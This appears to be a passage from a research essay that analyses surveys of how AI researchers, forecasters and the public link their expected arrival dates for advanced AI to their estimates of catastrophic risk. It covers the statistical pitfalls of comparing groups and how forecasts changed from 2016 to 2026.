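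Most polls of the public measure how concerned people are about extinction, not how likely they think it is. Someone who puts the chance at 2% can be very concerned because the outcome would be so terrible, while someone who puts it at 30% may rarely worry because they can't do anything about it.

In YouGov's *How concerned, if at all, are you about the possibility that AI* (2023), 46% of the 20,810 US adults surveyed were very or somewhat concerned about AI causing "the end of the human race on Earth". Respondents could be concerned about extinction without expecting it or thinking it likely. MarketingProfs reports a figure of 36% for late 2024, and the Future of Life Institute reports 37% for March 2025. Concern may have fallen only because people were thinking about extinction less, and not because they thought it less likely.

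Jamie Elsey and David Moss of the research organisation Rethink Priorities thought that YouGov's question mixed up how probable people think extinction is, how bad it would be, and how anxious they feel. In April 2023, they asked 2,444 US adults about worry and likelihood separately. They estimate that 28% of the population worried at least a fair amount in daily life about AI's negative effects. An estimated 9% thought extinction from AI was at least moderately likely within 10 years, and 22% thought so for within 50 years. Asked for the most likely cause of human extinction, 4% picked AI and 42% picked nuclear war.

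Deadlines seem to explain much of the gap between YouGov's 46% and these lower figures. In a second YouGov poll that month, which set no deadline, 46% were concerned about extinction from AI and 44% called it very or somewhat likely. The two AIMS figures are also close together. These similar totals suggest that the public isn't simply worrying about something it considers remote. However, they don't show that the same people gave both answers, and "somewhat likely" could mean 10% to one person and 60% to another.

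People may also worry more about extinction from AI if they expect it sooner, even if they think it no more likely. Suppose two people both put the chance of eventual extinction from AI at 20%, but one expects the danger within ten years and the other in two centuries. The first has more reason to fear for their own children. A survey could therefore find that early dates go with worry even if they are unrelated to the probability people assign to extinction. The AIMS data could test this, since the same people gave dates and answered questions about both worry and probability.

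The closest published analysis is a regression by Elsey and Moss. Worry was most strongly associated with expecting more harm than good from AI, less strongly with thinking extinction likely within 50 years, and least with thinking that AI will become more intelligent than people. However, each association was estimated with the other beliefs held constant. If people worry about superhuman AI because they think it could kill everyone, controlling for their belief in extinction removes much of that association. Respondents also said only whether they expected AI to surpass people, not when, so their answers can't be used to calculate a correlation with dates.

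Its demographic breakdowns give mixed evidence on whether expecting superhuman AI goes with worrying about it. Older people were more sceptical that AI would surpass human intelligence and less likely to think it could cause extinction. Women were also more sceptical than men about superhuman AI, but they expected more harm from AI and were more supportive of a pause in its development.

Elsey and Moss recruited their sample through Prolific, an online platform, and adjusted it statistically to match the population. Pauketat, Ladak and Anthis (2026) gave the same survey to Prolific users and a nationally representative sample in late 2024 for *Prolific Data May Misestimate Some AI Attitudes*. The Prolific users saw AI as less threatening, and demographic differences didn't account for the gap. Elsey and Moss's adjustment may therefore not be enough, and the 9% and 22% may be somewhat too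 low.

Kestin and Soares asked directly for probabilities, but not for dates. Their 89 respondents had chosen to attend a Harvard talk in March 2026 based on the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, so they can't represent the public. Before the talk, 93% agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, but 43% put the probability of extinction or severe disempowerment below 40%, so at least 36% must have done both. After the event, the median answer had risen from the 40–60% bracket to 60–80%. Without dates, we can't tell whether the talk also persuaded people that AI would arrive sooner.

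### The public in LEAP

In LEAP, the Forecasting Research Institute asks a sample of the public the same questions it asks experts and superforecasters, which makes the groups easier to compare. It asked about software tasks and AI's overall effect in one wave, and about major harm in the next.

| LEAP, April to June 2026 | Public | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI completes eight-hour software tasks with 80% success (median year) | 2037 | 2030 | 2028 |
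| AI causes at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by the end of 2050 (median probability) | 35% | 62% | 70% |
| AI will have a positive effect on the US over 20 years (share who agree) | 42.0% | 57.5% | 69.8% |

The groups that gave earlier dates also gave higher probabilities of a major harm event, but viewed AI more favourably. These answers are compatible because a single accident that kills 50 people would count as a major harm event, and someone can expect several such accidents and still think AI will do more good than harm.

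The harm question has a deadline, so the public's later expected arrival date probably explains some of its lower forecast. The public also expects AI to have less impact by 2040. Its average forecast was 7.25, compared with 8.06 for the experts, on a scale where 7 is a technology of the decade and 8 a technology of the century. Its less favourable view seems to concern everyday life more than disasters. In the survey, 36.9% of the public thought AI would make people better at difficult decisions, compared with 58.3% of experts.

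In 2018, the public expected advanced AI sooner than experts did. GovAI combined its respondents' forecasts the same way AI Impacts had combined those of machine learning researchers in 2016. The public's combined forecast gave a 50% chance of HLMI by 2026, compared with 2061 for the researchers. The definition given to the public was easier to meet, but GovAI doubted that this explained such a large gap. The public was also more pessimistic about the outcome, with an average of −0.17 on a scale from −2 to +2, against +0.08 for the researchers. The public therefore took a less favourable view than the experts in both comparisons, even though it expected advanced AI earlier than they did in this one and later in the other.

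The public's apparent shift to later dates may reflect differences between the survey questions rather than a change in opinion. In the 2025 poll for the Future of Life Institute, about half of US adults expected expert-level AI within two years, and the description they had read included writing the software that runs critical infrastructure. LEAP's public sample gave 2037 for a less demanding milestone, AI that reliably completes eight-hour software tasks. The 2025 respondents picked a period from a list that began with "already exists", while LEAP's panelists forecast a specific benchmark.

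Many people probably don't have a settled view. In a Yahoo/YouGov (2025) poll, 61% of US adults thought it likely that AI would never surpass human intelligence and 64% thought it likely that AI would be able to do any intellectual task, according to Android Central. At least a quarter must have called both likely. Both could be true if AI matched human intelligence but never exceeded it, but few forecasters expect that. When opinions are this unsettled, which group appears to expect powerful AI sooner can depend on the survey used. LEAP's experts would appear to expect it later than the public if they were compared with the 2025 poll instead of LEAP's own public sample.

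## Differences between groups and differences within them

Most of the published evidence on AI timelines and risk compares groups, such as superforecasters and AI experts. The −0.25 from the Summit on Existential Security seems to be the only published correlation between the dates individuals gave and their risk estimates. Whether group comparisons can substitute for more correlations of this kind depends on how much of the overall correlation comes from differences between groups and how much from differences within them.

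### Splitting the covariance

Covariance is r before scaling: the average, over everyone, of each person's distance from the average date times their distance from the average risk. When people belong to groups, it splits exactly into two parts:

total covariance = average covariance inside the groups + covariance of the group averages

In symbols, with X for the date, Y for the risk estimate, G for the group and E for an average:

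Cov(X, Y) = E[Cov(X, Y | G)] + Cov(E[X | G], E[Y | G])

The within-group part depends on whether people who give earlier dates than the rest of their group also give higher risk estimates. The between-group part depends only on the group averages, so it is the only part that readers can calculate from published averages. Larger groups count for more in both parts.

Take two groups of equal size, roughly like the machine learning researchers of 2023 and the Summit attendees of 2026:

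| | Researchers | Safety leaders |
|---|---|---|
| Mean year | 2047 | 2034 |
| Mean risk | 16% | 34% |
| Standard deviation of years | 25 (assumed) | 4 (estimated from the quartiles and range) |
| Standard deviation of risk | 20 points (assumed) | 24.2 points |
| r inside the group | 0 (assumed) | −0.25 |

The 2047 figure is the year when Grace and colleagues' averaged forecast reaches 50%, which isn't quite the mean of individual respondents' years. The two surveys also took place more than two years apart and used different definitions of advanced AI and different risk questions.

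The covariance within each group is 0 for the researchers and −0.25 × 4 × 24.2 = −24.2 for the safety leaders, which averages to −12.1. The group averages differ by 13 years and 18 points, so each group lies 6.5 years and 9 points from the overall average, in opposite directions. The covariance between the groups is therefore −6.5 × 9 = −58.5. The total covariance is −70.6, and about 83% of it comes from the difference between the groups.

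To get r, divide by the standard deviations of the pooled answers. Variances split in the same way as covariances:

- years: √(320.5 + 42.25) = 19.0
- risk: √(492.8 + 81) = 24.0

The pooled r is −70.6 / (19.0 × 24.0), or about −0.15, so the relationship accounts for about 2% of the variation among individuals. The correlation between the two group averages is exactly −1 because a straight line always passes through two points, so anyone who saw only the averages would find a perfect relationship.

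The pooled r depends heavily on the assumed spread of the researchers' dates. It would be −0.26 if their standard deviation were 12.5 years and −0.08 if it were 50 years. It also depends on the assumption that r is 0 among the researchers. An r of −0.10 among them would make the pooled figure −0.21, and an r of +0.10 would make it −0.10. The assumed spread in risk estimates matters much less, since the researchers' actual spread of 23 points still gives −0.15.

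When surveys are combined, the correlation also depends partly on how many people the analyst includes from each. Pooling the roughly 800 researchers who presumably gave both answers with the Summit's 59 respondents gives an r of only −0.03.

### Reading individuals from group averages

The ecological fallacy is assuming that a correlation between groups also holds between individuals. The classic demonstration is Robinson's *Ecological Correlations and the Behavior of Individuals* (1950), which used the 1930 US census. The correlation between the share of residents who were Black and the share who were illiterate was 0.946 across nine regions, but the correlation between being Black and being illiterate was 0.203 across individuals.

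The correlation between foreign birth and illiteracy even changed sign. It was positive across individuals (0.118), because about 10% of foreign-born people were illiterate, compared with 3% of people born in the US. Across the nine regions it was −0.619, because immigrants lived mostly in regions where illiteracy was low.

Group totals don't show how two traits overlap. Among New England residents aged ten and over, 76,000 were Black and 244,000 were illiterate. Only 4,000 were both, but that number could have been anything from 0 to 76,000 without changing either total. Similarly, a survey's average date and average risk don't show whether the respondents who gave earlier dates also gave higher risks.

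Robinson also gave an equation that links the correlations. Rearranged, it is

r = η_X η_Y r_B + √(1 − η_X²) √(1 − η_Y²) r_W

where r_B is the correlation between group averages, r_W is the correlation inside the groups (computed from the averaged covariance and variances), and η_X² and η_Y² are the shares of the variation in dates and in risk that lie between groups. In the example of researchers and safety leaders, those shares are only 12% and 14%. The perfect correlation of −1 between the averages therefore contributes just −0.13 to r.

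Larger groups tend to make the problem worse. In the census data, the correlation between race and illiteracy was 0.773 across the 48 states and rose to 0.946 when Robinson merged them into nine regions. Surveys about AI usually use even coarser groupings, comparing only two or three groups.

Even a statistically significant correlation between group averages does not show that the measures correlate among individuals. *Bats, bugs, and babies* (Marx-Stoelting, Tralau and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with 16 invented people in four groups. The group averages correlate at 0.998, with a 95% interval from 0.87 to 1.00, while the correlation among the 16 individuals is −0.07.

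### Narrow ranges of dates

The Summit's r could be weak partly because the attendees largely agreed on dates. If each year of delay lowers risk estimates by b points on average, then

r = −bs / √(b²s² + e²)

where s is the standard deviation of the dates and e is how much risk estimates vary among people who give the same date. At the Summit, b was about 1.5 points per year and e about 23 points. The next table keeps both fixed and changes only the spread of dates.

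| Standard deviation of dates | r |
|---|---|
| 2 years | −0.13 |
| 4 years (the Summit) | −0.25 |
| 8 years | −0.46 |

Each year of delay changes the risk estimate by the same amount in every row. A study that reports r for a group with similar dates should therefore also report the slope, in points per year. Selecting people by their risk estimates, as the Forecasting Research Institute did with the sceptics in its adversarial collaboration, distorts the slope as well as r.

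A more varied group would not necessarily show a very strong correlation. If the average risk estimate fell by 1.5 points for each year later that people expect AGI, it would reach zero for those who expect it around 2057. Many researchers give later dates than that, so the relationship has to flatten somewhere.

The same arithmetic is evidence against a single rule linking dates to risk for everybody. The gap between the researchers and the safety leaders is 1.4 points per year, close to the Summit's 1.5, which is consistent with such a rule. But if the researchers' dates have a standard deviation of 25 years, that rule alone would give their risk estimates a standard deviation of about 35 points. The actual figure was 23, so something other than dates must explain at least part of the gap.

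### How joining a field changes the correlation

Some people join AI safety because they expect powerful AI soon and others because they fear it, and this selection alone can change how the two beliefs correlate among those who join. *Clarifying the causes of consistent and inconsistent findings in genetics* describes a university that admits applicants with high academic ability, high sporting ability or both. Even if the two abilities are unrelated among applicants, they are negatively correlated among students, because a student who is bad at sport must have been admitted for academic ability.

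*Collider scope* (Munafò, Tilling and colleagues, 2017) gives a real example of this from a British study of mothers and children. Across 7,046 mothers, a genetic score that predicts smoking was unrelated to whether the mother had a degree. The study's organisers had also picked a smaller group of families who had given DNA samples on several occasions, and non-smokers and graduates were overrepresented in this group. Among 791 mothers in it, a higher genetic score for smoking was associated with more education (p = 0.03).

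An invented example shows what could happen in AI safety. Suppose that 4,000 of 10,000 computer scientists expect AGI early and 6,000 expect it late. Half of the first group and a third of the second are worried about it, so r between date and worry is −0.17. Of the people who are neither worried nor expecting AGI early, 2% go into AI safety. Of those with exactly one of these two reasons, 6% do. The correlation within the field then depends on how many of the people with both reasons join:

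| Share who join, among people with both reasons | Worried, among members with early dates | Worried, among members with late dates | r in the field |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6% | 50% | 60% | +0.10 |
| 12% | 67% | 60% | −0.07 |
| 18% | 75% | 60% | −0.15 |
| 36% | 86% | 60% | −0.26 |

If expecting AI early or being worried about it makes someone as likely to join as both reasons together, the correlation between early dates and worry reverses within the group. Members with late dates are then more worried, because most of them joined out of worry. If each reason triples the chance of joining (2% with neither, 6% with one, 18% with both), the correlation hardly changes. If people rarely join without both reasons, the correlation becomes stronger than among computer scientists in general.

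Nobody seems to have measured these rates. The last row is plausible because someone who expects AGI soon but isn't worried might prefer to help build it, and someone who worries about a distant AGI can put off changing careers. If so, the Summit's −0.25 would overstate the strength of the correlation among AI researchers in general. But a person who thinks the risk is 50% may well join whatever their timeline, which counts against the last row.

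The size of the distortion is also uncertain. Munafò and colleagues found only tiny false associations in simulations, with coefficients below 0.01, but they simulated traits with only an indirect link and selection much milder than joining a small field and then being invited to a meeting of its leaders.

The same problem can arise inside a broad survey when an analyst looks only at the respondents who have thought most about advanced AI. If some of them thought about it because they feared it and others because they expected it soon, the correlation among them will differ from the correlation in the full sample.

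### What each comparison can support

Pooling answers to differently worded questions can weaken a correlation as well as create one. The covariance split can be used to estimate how much pooling ESPAI's randomly assigned date questions would weaken r. Suppose the true r is −0.30 and the dates for any one wording have a standard deviation of 25 years. Pooling people who named years with people who named probabilities, whose forecasts were 17 years apart, would weaken r only to −0.28. Pooling HLMI and FAOL dates, which were 69 years apart, would weaken it to −0.18.

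Differences in wording between surveys are harder to account for, because the respondents differ too. If half of the 13-year gap between the researchers and the safety leaders came from the Summit's easier definition and later survey date, the pooled correlation would weaken from r = −0.15 to −0.09.

Two of the figures in the table below are rough estimates. The first uses the standard deviations assumed earlier and ESPAI's regional medians in place of means. The second treats the XPT's superforecasters and AI experts as equal groups and uses the logarithm of risk. Individual estimates in the XPT varied so much that even an eightfold gap between the groups would account for only about 7% of the variation. By Robinson's equation, the gap can contribute at most √0.07, or about 0.27, to the size of r, even if group membership completely determined people's dates.

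| Comparison | What it mixes | What it can support about individuals |
|---|---|---|
| ESPAI 2023, by region of first degree | Regions, but not professions, years or wordings | Regional differences alone would produce an r of about −0.03. |
| ESPAI 2023, by amount of thought | People with different levels of interest | It can't link dates to risk, because there are no dates for each group. |
| XPT superforecasters and AI experts | Professions and social circles | The gap contributes at most −0.27 to r and gives no information about the correlation inside either group. |
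| Sceptics and concerned participants | People picked for their opposite views on risk | It identifies which dates the camps dispute, but would exaggerate r. |
| ESPAI 2023 and the Summit | Professions, years and wordings | It supports almost nothing, since any of the three could explain the gap. |
| LEAP's public, experts and superforecasters | Professions | Three averages can't show whether panelists with earlier dates expect more harm. |
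| US public in 2018 and researchers in 2016 | Professions, years and wordings | It supports nothing about individuals in either group. |
| US adults in 2025, by knowledge of AI | People sorted by a score that partly measures worry | Expecting superhuman AI may go with taking extinction seriously, but the score could create the link. |
| Eight public figures | Professions, years and wordings, person by person | The correlation describes these eight statements and nobody else. |
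| Summit attendees with dates up to 2032 and after | Nothing, since all answered the same survey | Attendees with earlier dates did favour more spending on misaligned AI. |

The last comparison is the most informative about individuals because the organisers sorted people by their own dates, not by profession or country. Any survey that collected both dates and risk estimates could include a similar table of average risk estimates for people who gave early, middle and late dates. Unlike a single correlation coefficient, the table would also show where the relationship flattens.

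## How the pattern changed from 2016 to 2026

Between 2022 and 2023, machine learning researchers' combined forecast for HLMI moved 13 years earlier, while their mean probability of an extremely bad outcome fell from 14% to 9%. Their average risk estimate would have risen if people became more afraid of AI whenever they came to expect it sooner. In 2022, superforecasters expected advanced AI later than experts did, but by 2026 they expected AGI slightly sooner. These group-level changes don't show whether the correlation between individuals' dates and risk estimates has stayed the same.

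### Researchers' answers by year

AI Impacts has kept the ESPAI questions almost identical since 2016, so results can be compared across years. The 2019 column in the table below comes from a separate survey by Zhang and colleagues, which defined HLMI differently. The other columns come mainly from Grace and colleagues.

| | 2016 | 2019 | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People who responded | 352 | 524 | 738 | 2,778 |
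| HLMI 50% likely by | 2061 | 2060 | 2060 | 2047 |
| FAOL 50% likely by | 2136 | | 2164 | 2116 |
| "Extremely good" outcome, median | 20% | 20% | 10% | 10% |
| "Extremely bad" outcome, median | 5% | 2% | 5% | 5% |
| "Extremely bad" outcome, mean | | | 14% | 9% |
| Share giving "extremely bad" at least 10% | | | 48% | 38% |
| Share wanting more priority for AI safety research | 49% | | 68% | 70% |

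Forecast dates and pessimism didn't move together from 2016 to 2022 or from 2022 to 2023. In the first period, the HLMI date moved by only one year and the FAOL date moved 28 years later, but researchers became more pessimistic. Their median probability of an extremely good outcome halved, and many more of them wanted society to prioritize AI safety research more. In the second period, both dates moved much earlier, but the risk estimates fell or stayed the same.

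The mean probability researchers gave to extremely bad outcomes fell in 2023, and their mean for extremely good outcomes also fell slightly. They seem to have moved away from both extremes, so the lower mean for bad outcomes doesn't show that they had become more hopeful.

The 13-year shift appears real. AI Impacts invited authors from six publication venues in 2023 and only two in 2022, but Grace and colleagues found that people from the four new venues had similar opinions to the rest. Among respondents who named years, the shift was very unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.0001). Grace and colleagues also treated both years' answers in the same way, which matters because, as Adamczewski stresses, the method of combining answers can move a date. When Zhang and colleagues reanalysed the 2016 answers with a different method, the HLMI date moved by three years, from 2061 to 2058.

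This also reversed an earlier trend. Zhang and colleagues, who reviewed 19 previous surveys, the first from 1972, had noted that forecasts moved later after 2016.

### A median stuck on a round number

The steady 5% median makes researchers' risk estimates look more stable than they were. In 2023, 42% of respondents gave extremely bad outcomes less than a 5% chance and 38% gave them at least 10%. Most of the remaining 20% presumably answered exactly 5%. The median stays at 5% as long as the middle respondent gives that answer.

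In 2022, 48% of respondents answered 10% or more, compared with 38% in 2023. With 559 answers in 2022 and 2,704 in 2023, this drop is more than four times its standard error, so it is very unlikely to be due to chance. If the 2022 share had been just over 50%, the median would have been at least 10%, and the 2023 survey would have appeared to show that researchers' fears had halved. The mean and the share answering 10% or more are therefore better guides to change than the median.

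### Why earlier dates may not have raised the risk

The question about extremely bad outcomes assumes HLMI will be developed and sets no deadline, so expecting it earlier should raise someone's answer only if they think HLMI is more dangerous when it comes early. Many researchers may not think so. In 2023, Grace and colleagues also asked what rate of AI progress over the next five years would make respondents most optimistic about humanity's future. About 35% chose slower progress than at present, 27% the current speed and 39% faster progress. In a group this divided, earlier dates could easily leave the average risk estimate unchanged.

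Even people who think early AI is more dangerous might not have changed their risk estimates much. In the Metaculus forecasts, the risk was much higher only if AGI arrived before 2040, and was almost the same for arrival in 2040 to 2060 as for later arrival. The researchers' near-term expectations shifted much less than their 50% date. The year by which they gave HLMI a 10% chance moved only from 2029 to 2027, and their dates for 32 specific tasks, such as folding laundry, moved one year earlier on average.

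Growing attention to AI risk may also have offset the effect of shorter timelines. Between the two surveys, OpenAI released ChatGPT, many people signed open letters about the dangers of AI, and governments began to discuss regulation. In the Forecasting Research Institute's adversarial collaboration, three of the concerned participants lowered their risk estimates because AI risk was getting more attention. If researchers reacted the same way, the events that shortened their timelines could also have made them less afraid.

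Differences between people at one time poorly predict how risk estimates change when everyone's timelines shift. At the Summit on Existential Security, attendees' risk estimates were about 1.5 percentage points higher for each year earlier that they expected AGI. At that rate, the researchers' 13-year shift towards earlier dates would have raised their mean risk estimate by about 20 points, but it fell by five.

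### The 2019 survey

Question wording may explain why Zhang and colleagues found a median of 2% for extremely bad outcomes when the surveys before and after theirs found 5%. They asked most respondents about machines that can do more than 90% of economically relevant tasks better than the median human paid to do them. This is an easier standard than ESPAI's, which covers every task, and less capable AI could seem less dangerous. Zhang and colleagues describe their respondents' views on HLMI's effects as consistent with those from 2016.

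An easier definition should also have produced an earlier date, but the 2019 answers gave 2060, compared with 2058 for the 2016 answers under the same method. Either the wording made little difference to dates, or researchers had become slightly more sceptical about the speed of progress and the easier definition masked this change.

Some evidence supports the second explanation. Zhang and colleagues also resurveyed people from the 2016 survey using the original definition, and could match 49 people's answers across the two surveys. As a group, these people moved their 50% date from 2062 to 2076, though the change wasn't statistically significant. About three years had passed between the surveys, so the expected wait for HLMI had grown by about eleven years.

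These 49 people are more useful for studying change than the much larger groups in the table because they all answered both surveys. If they also answered the outcome question both times, an analyst could check whether those who moved their forecast dates earlier also raised their risk estimates. The correlation would have to reach about 0.28 in either direction for its 95% interval to exclude zero, so only a fairly strong relationship could be detected.

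### The missing 2024 results

AI Impacts ran ESPAI again in 2024, and in 2025 it described the results as "coming soon". When AlexChalk (2025) asked for newer surveys in *AI Researcher Surveys with Similar Results to Katja Grace, 2024?*, Katja Grace, who leads ESPAI, replied in July that the 2024 results should be out soon. Neither those results nor any later wave seems to have appeared. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review from April, still uses the 2023 figures.

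The latest ESPAI results date from less than a year after the release of ChatGPT, so they can't show how researchers have reacted to progress since then.

Researchers' opinions may have changed. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports a survey in which more than half of the AI researchers questioned favoured slowing or stopping the development of frontier AI, compared with the 35% who preferred slower progress in ESPAI's 2023 survey. But ESPAI asked what would make researchers optimistic, not what they think should happen. Researchers might also favour a slowdown because of job losses or misinformation, so support for one doesn't show how likely they think a catastrophe is.

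### Superforecasters no longer give later dates

In the 2022 XPT, the median superforecaster expected advanced AI by 2060 and the median AI expert by 2046. In Wave 8 of LEAP, which ran from 20 April to 11 May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked when AGI would arrive, assuming it comes before 2100. The superforecasters' median was 2047 and the experts' was 2050.

The superforecasters' dates of 2060 and 2047 aren't directly comparable, because the second, from LEAP, is conditional on AGI arriving before 2100. The median panelist in both groups gave that an 80% chance, so AGI is 50% likely overall when the conditional probability reaches 62.5% (50% divided by 80%). The experts' conditional forecast was 50% by 2050 and 75% by 2065, so it passes 62.5% in about 2057. If the superforecasters' forecast is similarly spread out, their unconditional date is around 2054, which reduces the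 apparent shift from 13 years to about six. These figures are rough, since each combines medians that may come from different people.

The difference in definitions biases the comparison in the opposite direction. LEAP's AGI is much harder to reach than the XPT's "advanced AI", and AI would presumably pass the XPT's four tests years before it could outperform top professionals in every non-physical occupation. If so, the superforecasters now expect "advanced AI" well before 2054, and their forecast has moved more than six years earlier since 2022.

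The experts' later dates, about 2057 in LEAP compared with 2046 in XPT, are probably due to the same change of definition and a different mix of experts rather than a real change of mind. The XPT figure comes from nine AI experts, while LEAP's expert panel includes economists and people who work on AI policy.

The difference between the two groups within each survey is easier to interpret, since both answered the same question. In 2022 the superforecasters' date was 14 years later than the experts', and in 2026 it was three years earlier. The superforecasters also expected AI to complete eight-hour software tasks sooner than the experts did. The safest conclusion is that the two groups now roughly agree about dates, because three years is a small difference when the middle half of the experts' forecast runs from 2039 to 2065.

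This undermines the idea that the more sceptical group expects AI later. If superforecasters still think an AI catastrophe is much less likely than experts do, their timelines can no longer explain the difference. LEAP's published summary doesn't show whether they still think this.

The reversal also shows how fragile comparisons between two groups are. If the superforecasters still give the lower risk estimates, the between-group correlation between date and risk went from −1 in 2022 to +1 in 2026. This could happen even if the relationship between dates and risk estimates within each group did not change.

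Superforecasters may have changed their dates because they had larger errors to correct. Todd found that they and the general public had underestimated the previous 18 months of AI progress the most. But the different mix of experts in LEAP could explain the new order equally well.

### Answers from the same people

LEAP surveys the same panel repeatedly, so its results can show whether estimates changed because panelists changed their minds or because the panel's membership changed. So far the Forecasting Research Institute has reported this breakdown for a question about AI's impact by 2040, which it asked in Wave 1 in summer 2025 and again in Wave 8. Panelists assigned probabilities to the levels of the Technological Richter Scale, devised by the statistician Nate Silver. Level 7 is a technology of the decade, such as credit cards, level 8 a technology of the century, such as electricity,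 and level 9 a technology of the millennium, such as agriculture.

| Mean expected level of AI's impact by 2040 | Wave 1 | Wave 8 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 7.86 | 8.06 | +0.20 |
| Superforecasters | 7.50 | 7.89 | +0.39 |
| Public | 7.18 | 7.25 | +0.07 |

Altogether, 264 experts and superforecasters answered both times. The superforecasters moved about twice as far as the experts and ended up close to them. In Wave 1, superforecasters most often considered "technology of the decade" the likeliest level, but by Wave 8 they most often chose "technology of the century".

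The averages don't show how much individual answers moved in both directions. While 74% of participants stayed within one level of their first answer, 15% moved up and 11% moved down by more than one level. Some of this movement is probably inconsistency, since people rarely spread probabilities over a scale the same way twice.

The scale ranks the size of AI's impact by 2040, whether good or bad, so an AI that cures most diseases and one that kills most people could both rank above electricity. It doesn't measure timelines directly, but a panelist who comes to expect AGI sooner will probably give a higher level, even if their view of its eventual importance hasn't changed. The repeat answers are therefore evidence that superforecasters now expect AI to have a larger impact by 2040, but not that they are more worried about it.

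Panelists' dates may already have changed since Wave 8. When the survey opened, the longest software tasks that AI could complete with 80% success took a human expert 1.5 hours. The median expert expected this to rise to 3.4 hours by the end of 2026. On 8 May, three days before the survey closed, METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model.

### New dates from forecasting groups in 2026

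The AI Futures Project revised its forecasts three times in 2026, each time to earlier dates. In April, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) reported that Kokotajlo's median date for an automated coder had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, and that Lifland's had moved by a similar amount. The length of software tasks that AI can complete was growing faster than they had thought, and Kokotajlo lowered his estimate of how long a task AI must be able to complete before it can replace a company's programmers. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) added forecasts based on how much AI speeds up programmers and on AI companies' revenue, which made their dates only slightly earlier.

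The third revision was much larger. In November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) forecast in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that a superhuman AI researcher would probably arrive in 2027 unless companies or governments deliberately slowed development. They define this roughly as AI so capable that a company would rather rely on it alone than on a team of the world's best human researchers without AI. In August, even Kokotajlo, who expected it soonest, had given only a 50% chance that it would arrive before 2029. The group also gives a 35% to 65% chance that, before 2028, AI will be better than top human experts at virtually all tasks.

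Their main evidence was METR's estimate that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, and that AI caused perhaps 80% of the acceleration. From this they calculated that AI alone had sped up progress by a factor of 1.7. Three months earlier, Kokotajlo's model had given less than a 4% chance of a speed-up that large by November.

Croxton reports in *‘I was seriously wrong’* (2026) that the forecasting group Sentinel also moved its date for superhuman AI that month, from 2031 to about 2028.

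Neither revision can be matched to a change in estimated risk. Lifland and colleagues warn that companies are not on track to align a superhuman AI researcher, and that using a misaligned one to improve AI further would leave humanity in an extremely bad position. They call for a pause or a substantial slowdown, but they don't seem to have published a new probability of catastrophe. Someone can call more urgently for a pause because less time remains, without thinking catastrophe has become more likely. It isn't clear whether Sentinel changed its risk estimate.

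After giving his risk estimate in April 2025, Kokotajlo lengthened his timeline by several years, then shortened it again in 2026. His case would be especially informative if he had restated his risk estimate each time, because we could see whether it follows his timeline.

The November update could also make timeline and takeoff forecasts appear more closely related than before. Evidence that AI is already speeding up AI research is a reason to expect both an earlier superhuman AI researcher and a shorter wait from there to superintelligence, so a group that accepts it may revise both forecasts together. But such a revision shows how forecasters react to one piece of news, and forecasts from members of one organisation reacting to the same METR report are hardly independent.

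### Whether the correlation itself has been stable

Surveys can have identical averages in two years even if the correlation has completely reversed. Take five invented forecasters who keep the same dates but change their risk estimates:

| Forecaster | Date in both years | Risk in the first year | Risk in the second year |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2030 | 20% | 1% |
| B | 2040 | 10% | 2% |
| C | 2047 | 5% | 5% |
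| D | 2060 | 2% | 10% |
| E | 2080 | 1% | 20% |

The median date is 2047 and the median risk is 5% in both years. The means are also the same, because the second year contains the same risk estimates in a different order, but the rank correlation goes from −1 to +1. Real groups are unlikely to change this much, though LEAP's repeat answers show that individuals can change their estimates a lot in both directions while the average barely changes.

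To test whether the correlation has been stable, researchers would have to calculate it from individual answers in several years, using the same questions and similar groups of people. They should also report the slope and the spread of dates, because r would weaken if the dates converged, even if the slope stayed the same.

No series of surveys seems to track how these correlations changed from 2016 to 2026. The Summit's correlation of −0.25 comes from a single meeting. If the organisers repeated the survey with another 59 people, the new correlation would have to be below about −0.56 or above about +0.11 to differ significantly from −0.25.

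ESPAI is the best source for a longer series, though nobody seems to have published a correlation coefficient for any year. If two thirds of the 559 people who answered the outcome question in 2022 also gave an HLMI date, comparing the two years could detect a change in r of about 0.11. The 2024 answers would add a third year. The LessWrong censuses of 2023 and 2024 could provide a second, shorter series, although the census-taker reworded the risk question between the two censuses.

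Even a full ESPAI series would mostly compare answers from different people. LEAP could show whether individuals who move their AGI dates earlier also raise their estimates of catastrophe risk, if the institute repeats its questions on both before the panel ends in 2028.
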